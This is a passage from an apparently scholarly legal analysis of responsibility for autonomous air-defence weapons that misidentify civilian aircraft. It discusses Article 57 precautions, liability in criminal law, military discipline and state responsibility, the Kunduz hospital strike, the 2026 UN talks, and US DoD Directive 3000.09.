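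The ICRC holds that commanders and other users must ensure in advance that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. On this view, the person who activates the weapon is the one who decides, but cannot offset a dangerous hour against nine safe ones. Taken literally, this standard would be impossible to meet, because any classifier can make an unexpected mistake. The ICRC moderates it by requiring users to account for relevant and reasonably foreseeable changes. With that qualification, the ICRC's position is the most convincing, because it identifies a responsible person without letting that person ignore the individual shots.

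### The duties at the base-defence battery

In the hypothetical case, the battery's software mistakes a stray airliner for a cruise missile. The planner is the commander who placed the battery near the route, staffed it and wrote its orders. The table follows the ICRC's approach to activation and the British interpretation of the duty to cancel.

| Duty | Approver | Supervisor | No human intervention |
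|---|---|---|---|
| Constant care | Everyone involved | Everyone involved | Everyone involved |
| Verify the target | Approver, using means the planner supplied | Activator, for everything the settings allow the weapon to attack | Activator, in the same way |
| Choose means and methods | Planner; approver, if waiting is an option | Planner and activator | Planner and activator |
| Judge proportionality | Approver, for this shot | Activator, for each foreseeable shot | Activator, for each foreseeable shot |
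| Warn civilians | Planner; approver by radio, if there is time | Planner and activator | Planner and activator |
| Cancel or suspend | Approver, and anyone able to abort the missile | Supervisor, if the error becomes apparent in time | Nobody after activation |

With a human in the loop, the approver decides upon the attack in the ordinary sense. The approver should call air traffic control if there is time. If the planner gave the battery no way to do so, the planner has to explain why.

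In the other two versions, verification depends mostly on the activator's settings. Speed is a poor way to tell cruise missiles from airliners, because many cruise missiles fly about as fast as an airliner. Height is better, since cruise missiles usually fly low and airliners cruise at around 10 kilometres. A maximum height for automatic fire would therefore protect most passing airliners, but not one descending to land. An activator who knew of a nearby airport would need some other precaution, such as excluding the approach path.

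A supervisor has a duty to verify only if he or she also makes a decision about the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher hold people who launch a weapon, program it or remotely change its engagement criteria responsible for the resulting attacks. By that reasoning, a supervisor who widens the sector halfway through the night has the same duties for the added airspace as the person who activated the weapon.

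The manufacturer's software misclassified the airliner as a missile, but the manufacturer is not in the table because it delivered the battery years earlier and did not plan or decide upon this attack. Article 36 of the Protocol covers that earlier stage by requiring states to review whether new weapons are lawful, but it places no duty on the company. Article 57 is mostly about the armed forces' choices, so an inquiry that used it as a checklist could miss a bad display or classifier.

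### A supervisor who cannot act in time

The duty to cancel arises only if the error "becomes apparent". A supervisor whose screen shows the airliner as a cruise missile, with no sign of doubt, does not breach the duty by letting the battery fire. A supervisor who recognizes the airliner only after the interceptor can no longer be recalled does not breach it either, because on the British understanding the duty applies only when cancelling is practically possible.

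It is harder to judge a supervisor who had ten seconds and did not look at an available camera image. The error never became apparent to the supervisor, but only because they did not look. Paragraph 2(b) alone does not clearly require anyone to search for errors. The duty of constant care probably does, at least for a soldier whose job is to watch the display. Nobody can examine twelve simultaneous tracks, however, so it would be unreasonable to apply the duty as though there were only one.

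A supervisor who learns of an error too late to stop the first shot may still have a duty to prevent the next. Suppose a camera shows wreckage and a controller reports a missing airliner while the battery is still in automatic mode. If the whole night's firing counts as one attack, it is still under way, and the supervisor must suspend it if other civilian aircraft are at risk. If each shot is a separate attack, the supervisor now has the information and the power to decide whether others follow, so failing to act has a legal significance it did not have before.

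If the supervisor cannot carry out a duty, Article 57 does not transfer it to someone else. But the activator already has a duty to take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack, and must consider how much the supervisor can do when deciding what those precautions are. If the supervisor will have half a second to intervene, the activator can't count supervision as a safeguard for individual shots and has to rely on other safeguards, mainly limits on targets, area and time.

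These limits can give people time to act. Suppose the activator allows automatic fire only in a sector at least 20 kilometres from the civilian route. An airliner that leaves the route and flies straight towards that sector at 900 kilometres an hour takes at least 80 seconds to reach it. During that time a controller may notice that it has strayed, and the crew can switch back to human approval. The battery would need approval to fire in the strip between the route and the sector, so some real missiles might get through. The activator would have to judge whether the base could accept that risk.

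Limits cannot fully replace a later decision to cancel, because they rest on what people know at activation. If an airliner strays much further than anyone had reason to expect, the activator may have taken every feasible precaution and the supervisor may have had no chance to intervene. In that case neither of them has breached Article 57, although forty civilians are dead. (Whether a breach leads to punishment or compensation is a separate matter.)

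### Must a human make the assessment?

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that people may do much of the legal assessment before launch. They suggest that an army could set a weapon's maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target, provided a human had first judged that level proportionate. They think it would generally be reasonable, during intense fighting, to accept one civilian death for the destruction of an enemy tank. If the situation changed, people could adjust the figure or decide not to use the weapon. They expect that, for the foreseeable future, humans will still make the actual decision through how they program the weapon and where they send it, and will remain fully responsible for that decision.

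A programmed limit of this kind would not have saved the airliner, because it depends on the software identifying the target correctly. The software had misidentified the airliner as a missile, so it would have counted no civilians aboard.

Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that the duty to choose the least harmful means allows an armed force to use an autonomous weapon only if no other readily available weapon could achieve the same military objective with less civilian harm. On a quiet night, automatic mode would be unlawful if a battery could wait for human approval without endangering the base and that approval would better protect airliners. The argument can also favour automation, because banning an autonomous weapon with better sensors or judgment than the alternatives could leave civilians in greater danger.

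The ICRC agrees that users are responsible for what they activate, but says that the people who plan, decide upon or execute an attack, not machines, must judge whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment. It argues that they can do this only under tight constraints, because users of autonomous weapons do not know the exact target, place or time of a strike. It wants a treaty to require effective supervision and to confine these weapons to places without civilians. By that standard, a battery beside an airline route would be a poor candidate for automatic mode, even if its supervisor had a good camera.

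In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp set out the argument that the law requires competent and reasonable analysis but not necessarily human analysis. Article 57 offers some support for this, because it does not specify how people must verify a target. But it places its duties on "those who plan or decide", which is an awkward description of software. An officer can use a classifier to help verify a target, much as officers use radar, but still owes the duty.

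Jensen and Sharp still want commanders to be able to override such weapons. They write that commanders who can't at least turn a weapon off "cannot be held responsible for an errant system". This is too generous as a general rule, because commanders have duties before activation whether or not the weapon has an off switch. A commander who knows it has none has more reason to limit the weapon's area and running time. Jensen and Sharp's point is stronger for a hidden defect, which they compare to unforeseeable weather.

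### The UN talks and the outcome of 2026

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts particular weapons. The discussions have long included limits on activation. In 2023 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

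The *Rolling text* (2025), a later and more detailed draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to ensure that a human assessed the legal obligations, and that those responsible could anticipate and control a weapon's effects. States could do this partly by limiting the weapon's targets, area, duration and number of engagements.

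These measures fit the activator's duties well, particularly the limit on engagements, which caps the damage from a repeated error. But the draft did not specify which human must assess the law, or when. It also let states choose between timely deactivation and a mechanism for the weapon to disable or destroy itself. A weapon that no human could stop might therefore be acceptable if it disabled itself.

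The text changed before the group adopted it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the latest draft in August 2026 but objected that it no longer restricted these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus may be a lawful target when someone activates the weapon but a protected object by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status, so restricting targets makes the activator's advance assessment more reliable.

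At the final session, the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, explained how he understood "specific group of targets", a disputed phrase in the definition of these weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, he said it means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. It does not cover a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. On this understanding, an activator who tells a battery to shoot at any cruise missile in a sector has set limits but has not selected the targets. The explanation helps define the weapons but does not settle who decides upon an attack under Article 57.

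Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated its own reading at the same session. It said that references to human judgment and control did not create new legal standards or require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the text did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human had already authorized. This reading leaves most of the responsibility for precautions with the person who activates the weapon.

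The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but statements at a meeting the following week showed that much disagreement remained. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, records Russia's view that human control is important, that each state should choose its form, and that there was no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but wanted to use the report as a basis for negotiating a protocol. Human Rights Watch likewise judged, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was sufficient to start negotiations.

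The United States also opposed a new binding instrument and argued that existing law was enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March. That position relies more on rules such as Article 57 and their customary equivalents, but it remains unclear how they apply to supervised weapons.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the November review conference open negotiations on a set of rules, but it did not. On 21 November, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker wording to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one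 of them could also block a future rule on how much time a supervisor must have.

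## Criminal, disciplinary and state liability in each configuration

Neglecting a precaution required by Article 57 is not in itself a war crime under either Additional Protocol I or the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Prosecutors have to prove an unlawful attack, including what the accused knew or wanted. Most people who make mistakes with weapons are therefore safe from a war crimes conviction, but they can still lose their posts, and their state may have to pay compensation.

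The relevant crimes are attacks on civilians, so the Patriot crews could not have committed them by shooting down allied military aircraft. The ICRC notes that militaries have generally used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, but it warns that these limits are loosening. If that continues, prosecutors will have more cases to consider.

### Approving a wrong engagement

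Under the Protocol, the accused must have attacked civilians "wilfully", and the attack must have killed or seriously injured someone. The Rome Statute does not require that anyone was hurt, but the accused must have directed the attack at civilians "intentionally". Article 30 of the Statute sets a general standard of "intent and knowledge", under which a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

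SIPRI (2022) compares how the two treaties deal with different states of mind. The table applies that analysis to an approver at the imaginary base-defence battery who fires on the airliner.

| Approver's state of mind | War crime under the Protocol? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Knows it is an airliner and wants to destroy it | Yes | Yes |
| Is practically certain it is an airliner but fires anyway | Yes | Yes |
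| Sees a serious risk that it is an airliner and fires without good reason | Probably | Disputed, probably not |
| Never thinks of an airliner but should have | No | No |
| Has every reason to believe it is a missile | No | No |

An approver who mistakes the airliner for a missile intends to destroy a missile. Even a careless mistake rules out the necessary intent, because neither treaty makes negligence a war crime. The mistake also defeats a charge of disproportionate attack, since an approver who thinks there are no civilians aboard does not expect to kill any. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes believed he was firing at a fighter, so he would have had this defence if the treaties had applied to him.

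Relying on software can make such a defence more common. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes how nobody may have the required state of mind when a person acts on an algorithm's output. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) gives the example of a pilot who attacks a convoy of refugees because sensor drones have classified it as military. The paper concludes that a human in the loop is no safeguard against failure, and that liability should depend on how the human and the machine interacted. It would matter, for instance, whether the pilot could see the vehicles and whether the drones had made the same mistake before.

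The law protected soldiers from prosecution for honest mistakes long before they used software, so this gap is not entirely new. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, nevertheless rejects the idea that war must always leave mistakes without accountability. Bo was replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who favours the use of autonomous weapons. They disagree partly about whether criminal law is the right way to deal with mistakes, since discipline and compensation do not require anyone to have intended harm.

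### Failing to veto an engagement

A supervisor is harder to convict, because the treaties describe these crimes as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Most national legal systems do treat a failure to act as a crime if the person had a legal duty to prevent the harm and was able to do so. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) gives the example of someone who could easily save a drowning person but chooses not to. In many countries a passer-by has no general duty to rescue a stranger, so a lifeguard would be a better example, and a closer match for a supervisor, because both have the job of watching for danger.

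Article 86 of the Protocol helps prosecutors somewhat, because it requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute considered a general rule on omissions but could not agree on one, and scholars still disagree about whether the Statute covers omissions. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) adds that crimes by omission are normally defined by a result, such as a death. The Protocol's version of unlawful attack requires such a result and the Rome Statute's does not, so an omission is again easier to prosecute under the Protocol.

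The supervisor's duty could come from Article 57's obligation to cancel an attack, although Bo acknowledges that monitoring an attack is arguably different from carrying it out. The supervisor must also have been able to act, so a supervisor who had half a second to react and no sign of an error should not be criminally liable.

Even if a supervisor had enough time to intervene, a conviction requires a guilty state of mind. The case for conviction is strongest, at least under the Protocol, when the supervisor has a minute, recognizes the airliner in a clear camera image and lets the battery fire. A supervisor who has the same minute but never looks at the image is probably only negligent, which is not enough for a conviction.

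*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2020) treats the supervisor as a "guarantor", a term from national criminal law for someone with a legal duty to control a danger. Bo argues that liability for omissions could partly close the responsibility gap, because courts would find it easier to assess causation and state of mind for an omission than for a human action that has passed through an autonomous process. But this would also make the supervisor easier to convict than anyone who had shaped that process.

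Bo's *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) would make the ability to intervene a condition of liability, and calls for a treaty obliging states to ensure human control. This approach would be fair if courts checked how much control the supervisor had. Otherwise a state could write "monitor all engagements" in a manual, give the supervisor too little time to do it, and still have someone to prosecute.

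### Activating a weapon that later errs

Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike* that the person who launches an attack, rather than the machine, carries it out, even if nobody can stop the weapon after activation. That person has performed the act that the law prohibits if civilians turn out to be the object of the attack, even if they became its object through a malfunction. The law treats a conventional weapon that goes astray in the same way. The activator's state of mind must still be proved.

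In the earlier example of 50 encounters, the chance of a wrong engagement was 39 per cent. An activator who knew this foresaw a serious risk, but was far from practically certain that the weapon would attack civilians. The activator could therefore be guilty of a war crime only if the law punishes recklessness.

A reckless person foresees the harm and takes an unjustifiable risk of causing it. Many civil law countries use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, in which the person foresees the harm and accepts it or is indifferent to it. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol interprets "wilfully" as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did the same. Some scholars still dispute this reading.

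Scholars disagree more sharply about the Rome Statute. Many think Article 30 excludes recklessness, because knowing that something may happen is different from knowing that it will. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC confirmed this strict view in the case against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, and also excluded *dolus eventualis*. Others reply that the Statute's article on war crimes uses its own term, "intentionally", which may allow a broader standard for unlawful attacks.

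A practical argument supports the broader reading. Attackers who fire without regard for who is there usually put civilians at risk without aiming at them. Neither treaty has a separate crime for every attack of this kind, so the ICC has prosecuted some of them as attacks on civilians. If "intentionally" excluded all risk-taking, most of these attackers would escape punishment.

A recklessness standard would leave room for legitimate military decisions, because recklessness requires the risk to be unjustifiable. Critics of the standard can point out that soldiers constantly take foreseen risks with civilian lives, and that the law of war often permits this. An activator who accepts a 39 per cent chance of error to stop an armoured column, after limiting where and for how long the weapon can operate, would have a defence, but one who accepts the same chance to save a few minutes of planning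 would not. Officers might still reasonably worry about how a court would judge them afterwards.

In ten such operations, with 500 encounters in all, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is over 99 per cent, so a prosecutor might argue that a commander who ordered all ten knew that an error would occur. But courts judge particular attacks, and the same reasoning would imply that any general who fought a long war intended its accidents. Gaeta suggests more modestly that the activator could have intent if they use a weapon that has already made wrong engagements. One earlier failure would rarely make the next one practically certain, so it is better evidence of recklessness than of intent.

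What the activator should have known depends partly on the people who developed and tested the weapon. SIPRI argues that users may assume these people acted in good faith. Using the weapon outside the conditions approved in its legal review, however, could help to prove the users' intent or knowledge. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* reports Bo's conclusion that even *dolus eventualis*, a more lenient standard, could still be insufficient in most cases where humans and machines work together, because automation changes what people can foresee.

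### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes, even those they did not order, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent, so the doctrine appeals to lawyers who want to close the responsibility gap.

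Command responsibility presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime. A weapon cannot form an intention, so it commits no crime that its commander could have prevented, and nobody can punish it afterwards. Some scholars would treat the weapon like a subordinate, but this conflicts with the principle states adopted in the UN talks that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. The doctrine also requires effective control. Commanders control soldiers through orders, training and discipline, but their control over a weapon depends on its design and on whether they can change its instructions.

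Command responsibility still applies to crimes committed by the people around the weapon. If a supervisor recognized an airliner and deliberately let the battery destroy it, a commander who had ignored the supervisor's earlier threats to do so could be liable. In an ordinary malfunction, however, neither the supervisor nor the machine has committed a crime for which the commander could be liable.

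In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes adapting the doctrine. He would require a weapon's design to let commanders understand its abilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least where and when it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected. In his example of a weapon that identifies tanks slightly less reliably than a human does, a commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and put up roadblocks. If jamming might cut the weapon off from its supervisor, the commander should decide beforehand whether it stops or continues.

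The duty to investigate addresses the hardest case, an error that nobody could foresee. Miller thinks commanders can excuse an error as unforeseeable only the first time it happens. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unknown fault, the commander may have done nothing unlawful, but could be criminally liable for continuing to use the bombs without investigating. If investigators cannot explain the weapon's decision, commanders may have to restrict it severely or stop using it.

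This is a good account of what commanders ought to do, but "only once" is too optimistic. A classifier can fail in many ways, each of which may be new, and a warning protects only the units that receive it. The proposal also goes further than existing criminal doctrine, since failing to investigate a malfunction is not the same as failing to punish a crime. States would probably have to create a separate offence for commanders who use a weapon without meeting these duties.

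### Dereliction of duty and loss of command

Military discipline has lower thresholds. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence to be derelict in a duty, whether wilfully or through neglect, if the service member knew or reasonably should have known of the duty. A written operating procedure can create such a duty. The offence doesn't require intent to harm or a civilian death, so it could cover friendly fire. Commanders can also reprimand people or remove them from their posts without a criminal trial, and can relieve officers of command simply because they have lost confidence in them.

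These standards are easy to apply to a supervisor. The duty to monitor is in writing, the roster shows who was at the console, and the system may have recorded what appeared on the screen. It is much harder to discipline the people who made the screen confusing. A manufacturer's engineers are normally outside military discipline. A procurement officer in uniform is subject to it, but may have followed every procedure and shared the decision with dozens of others. Prosecutors also generally have only five years to bring a charge of dereliction, and a weapon's design may be decades old.

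A supervisor has a defence. The US Manual for Courts-Martial distinguishes neglect from ineptitude, giving the example of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training but fails to qualify. If honest inability excuses the recruit, it should also excuse a supervisor who failed to check twelve tracks in ten seconds, which nobody could do. The defence is less useful against a reprimand or removal from a post, because these do not require proof of an offence.

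Supervisors are easy to discipline, but the outcome of the Patriot inquiries suggests that armed forces may not usually do so. The imbalance could still affect future cases, and armed forces could reduce it by writing equally specific duties for officials who test weapons and circulate reports of faults.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

An American attack in Afghanistan shows what discipline can follow when people approve and carry out the whole attack themselves. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130U gunship supporting American and Afghan forces fired on a trauma centre in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), killing 42 people. The intended target was an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away.

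CENTCOM (2016), the US military command responsible for the region, said the strike resulted from human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, and that fatigue also contributed. An initial investigation had found that an error in the aircraft's mapping system led the crew off target, according to Lincoln Daily News. Neither the aircrew nor the ground force knew that the building was a hospital.

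The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. CENTCOM said this was not a war crime, a label "typically reserved for intentional acts", but MSF disagreed. CENTCOM's explanation would be enough if a war crime required intent or knowledge. If recklessness were sufficient, investigators would also have to ask whether anyone had recognized a serious risk that the building was protected and fired anyway. The finding that nobody knew it was a hospital does not rule this out.

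The investigation identified 16 service members for possible discipline. The sanctions included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining, and three aircrew members had to go before boards that reviewed their flight certification. A two-star general was among those disciplined (KPBS, 2016). None of the 16 faced a court martial (RFE/RL, 2016), although a reprimand or suspension can effectively end a military career (Associated Press, *About 16 military disciplines in Afghanistan hospital attack*, 2016).

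Kunduz is a useful benchmark because the errors were serious, the victims were civilians and people made every decision to fire. The sanctions were only administrative, so an American supervisor who failed to veto a mistaken engagement through an honest mistake would probably not be punished more harshly. Discipline also reached well above the aircrew, so an inquiry need not stop at the person closest to the weapon. But CENTCOM reported no sanction for anyone who designed or bought the equipment that failed.

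Sixteen people faced action after Kunduz and apparently none did after the Patriot shootdowns, but the circumstances differed too much for the comparison to prove that armed forces treat supervisors more leniently than approvers.

### When the state is responsible

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and requires compensation "if the case demands". The general law of state responsibility requires fault only if the rule that the state broke requires it. It also covers omissions and earlier failures, such as fielding a weapon without an adequate legal review.

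State responsibility still requires a breach, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake is one. Some hold that the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" covers only deliberate attacks, or that it implicitly permits reasonable mistakes. Gaeta thinks that a reasonable mistake is still a violation by the state. Her view separates the state's duty to repair the harm from whether a soldier deserves punishment, which is particularly useful when a supervisor had no real chance to prevent the error.

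Scholars also disagree about which human connects the state to the attack. The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin, whose work Gaeta discusses, looks for a person whose conduct caused the breach. When an operator can override an autonomous weapon, Boutin looks mainly to the political and military leaders who authorized it and set its limits, because the operator has limited ability to abort. When nobody can intervene, she finds the link to any human too weak and would treat the weapon itself as acting under the state's direction. Gaeta replies that no such causal link is necessary, because the armed forces used the weapon and what they do is an act of the state in all three configurations.

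Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. After Kunduz, it made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

### Suing the manufacturer

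Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 also sued the companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims. US law bars suits against the government over the military's combatant activities in wartime, and the court held that the families could not avoid that bar by suing the manufacturers instead.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about the death of a Marine helicopter pilot, the Supreme Court gave manufacturers another defence. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. The last condition encourages companies to disclose faults. The first might be harder to meet for a classifier that learns from data, if the government specified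 how accurate it should be but not how it should work. Even if this defence failed, the rule in *Koohi* could block a claim arising from combat.

The table summarizes the main forms of liability for an attack that mistakenly hits civilians.

| Form of liability | Human approves | Human supervises | No human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | Approver, if the attack was intentional; probably also if reckless under the Protocol | Supervisor, only with a duty, a real chance to stop the attack and a guilty state of mind; uncertain under the Rome Statute | Activator, if the attack was intentional; probably also if reckless under the Protocol |
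| Command responsibility | Commander, if the approver commits a crime | Commander, if the supervisor or activator commits a crime | Commander, if the activator commits a crime |
| Military discipline | Approver, for a careless check | Supervisor, for neglecting to monitor; activator, for careless settings | Activator, for careless settings or ignoring the weapon's limits |
| State responsibility | Yes, if the attack broke the law | Yes, if the attack broke the law | Yes, if the attack broke the law |
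| Manufacturer's liability in US courts | Unlikely for combat use | Unlikely for combat use | Unlikely for combat use |

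## How US Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons and assigns sign-off

Courts and disciplinary boards rarely hold accountable the people who designed, tested or bought a weapon, but the Pentagon gives those people duties in advance. Many of these duties are in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal policy meant to reduce the probability and consequences of "unintended engagements". These are uses of force that harm people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including through unacceptable collateral damage. Destroying the airliner in the base-defence example would be an unintended engagement.

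The policy applies to lethal and non-lethal weapons, but not to cyber weapons, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers to the target, or mines. Captor, the Navy mine that released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine, would presumably be exempt, even though nobody chose its individual targets.

### Sorting weapons by who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon mainly by whether an operator selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous because they need no further input to fire, even though a supervisor can override them. A supervised gun such as Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore autonomous in the Pentagon's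 terms, although many people take the word to mean that nobody is watching the weapon.

| Pentagon category | Nearest configuration | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | One selection can cover a group of targets, and the weapon may time the shots |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | The operator must be able to stop engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" |
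| Other autonomous (no separate name) | Human out of the loop | Could include a weapon with a stop control that works too slowly to count as supervision |

A "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model. An operator who sends a weapon after six tanks that a scout has just reported has selected its targets, but one who sends it after any enemy tank in the valley has not. The single decision to attack the six tanks may lead to six engagements, so the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category is broader than the in-the-loop configuration, in which a person approves each engagement.

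The directive also defines autonomous weapons by what they can do but semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend them to do, so the same weapon could meet both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognize and track targets by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. If that is how the drones work in service, an operating procedure may be the main thing keeping them out of the autonomous category. When officials decide whether a weapon needs special approval, they treat it as autonomous if it is intended to have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

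None of these categories requires a human in the loop. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The person who activates a weapon can exercise that judgment hours before it fires. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances in which the weapon operates. Vague wording is reasonable in a policy that covers both torpedoes and anti-missile guns, but it gives investigators little basis for judging a particular supervisor's half-second decision.

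### What senior officials have to approve

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and military planners supports them.

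The first review is about the design and the plans for testing it. The officials have to verify that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment;
- the weapon will complete engagements within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator for more input;
- its design and planned use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures;
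- there are plans to test it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures;
- any artificial intelligence (AI) in it will follow the Pentagon's ethical principles;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The second review requires evidence that the weapon fulfills these intentions. Testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, see the weapon's status, and know how to switch its functions on and off. Someone must also be watching for changes in the weapon's surroundings or use that could make it fail. The legal review must be complete.

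Much of this would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, whose training did not prepare them for false alarms. The timing is less helpful, because formal development starts only after engineers have completed a preliminary design, and proof that crews can use the weapon is not due until the second review. By then the armed forces have paid for most of the work, and a reviewer who finds that nobody can supervise the weapon properly has to hold up a nearly finished product. *Machine Failing* found a similar weakness in Patriot's development.

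A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Officials must therefore judge whether a software update changes the weapon that much. Making a classifier slightly faster probably would not require a new review, but adding trucks to the targets of a weapon that previously attacked only radars probably would.

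In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers. A waiver removes only the senior review, so the duties to test the weapon, train its operators and check its legality remain. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records that Congress enacted a provision on notification of waivers under the directive. Congress also amended an earlier law on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons to cover legal reviews.

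It is hard to tell how demanding the senior review is in practice. Breaking Defense reported that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson in 2019, no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Officials may have rejected bad proposals early, classified most weapons as exempt, or had few candidates, but the public record does not show which.

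### Four exemptions

The senior review is not required for four kinds of weapon:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act as autonomous ones.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) to defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft locally against attacks that arrive very fast or in overwhelming numbers.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel to defend deployed drones or other uncrewed vehicles.
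4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which could include a jammer that disables drones.

Of the two exemptions for supervised weapons, the one for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader in one respect, because it does not require the attack to be fast or large. This is odd, since letting a real missile through does less harm if it hits a drone than if it hits a barracks. Under the cost rule for vetoes, the supervisor of a gun that protects only equipment should stop it on weaker evidence, and the commander has less reason to use automatic fire at all.

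### Three weapons on the flow chart

The 2023 text includes a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs the senior review. A pilot fires a homing missile like the AMRAAM at a chosen aircraft, and nobody controls the last part of its flight. The directive still classes the missile as semi-autonomous, and so exempts it from the review, if users follow procedures that maximize the chance that its radar will find only the chosen target. If the radar picks up an airliner instead, that alone does not change the missile's category, because the definition depends on intention and procedure. But a pilot who fired it into an empty sector, hoping it would find something, would be using it as an autonomous weapon.

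The second case is a gun that defends a staffed base against rockets, with a soldier at the console who can stop it. The gun is autonomous because it selects its own targets. But it too is exempt, because it is supervised, it attacks equipment, it defends one place and the rockets arrive within seconds. It would lose the exemption if the army wanted it to fire automatically at people approaching the fence.

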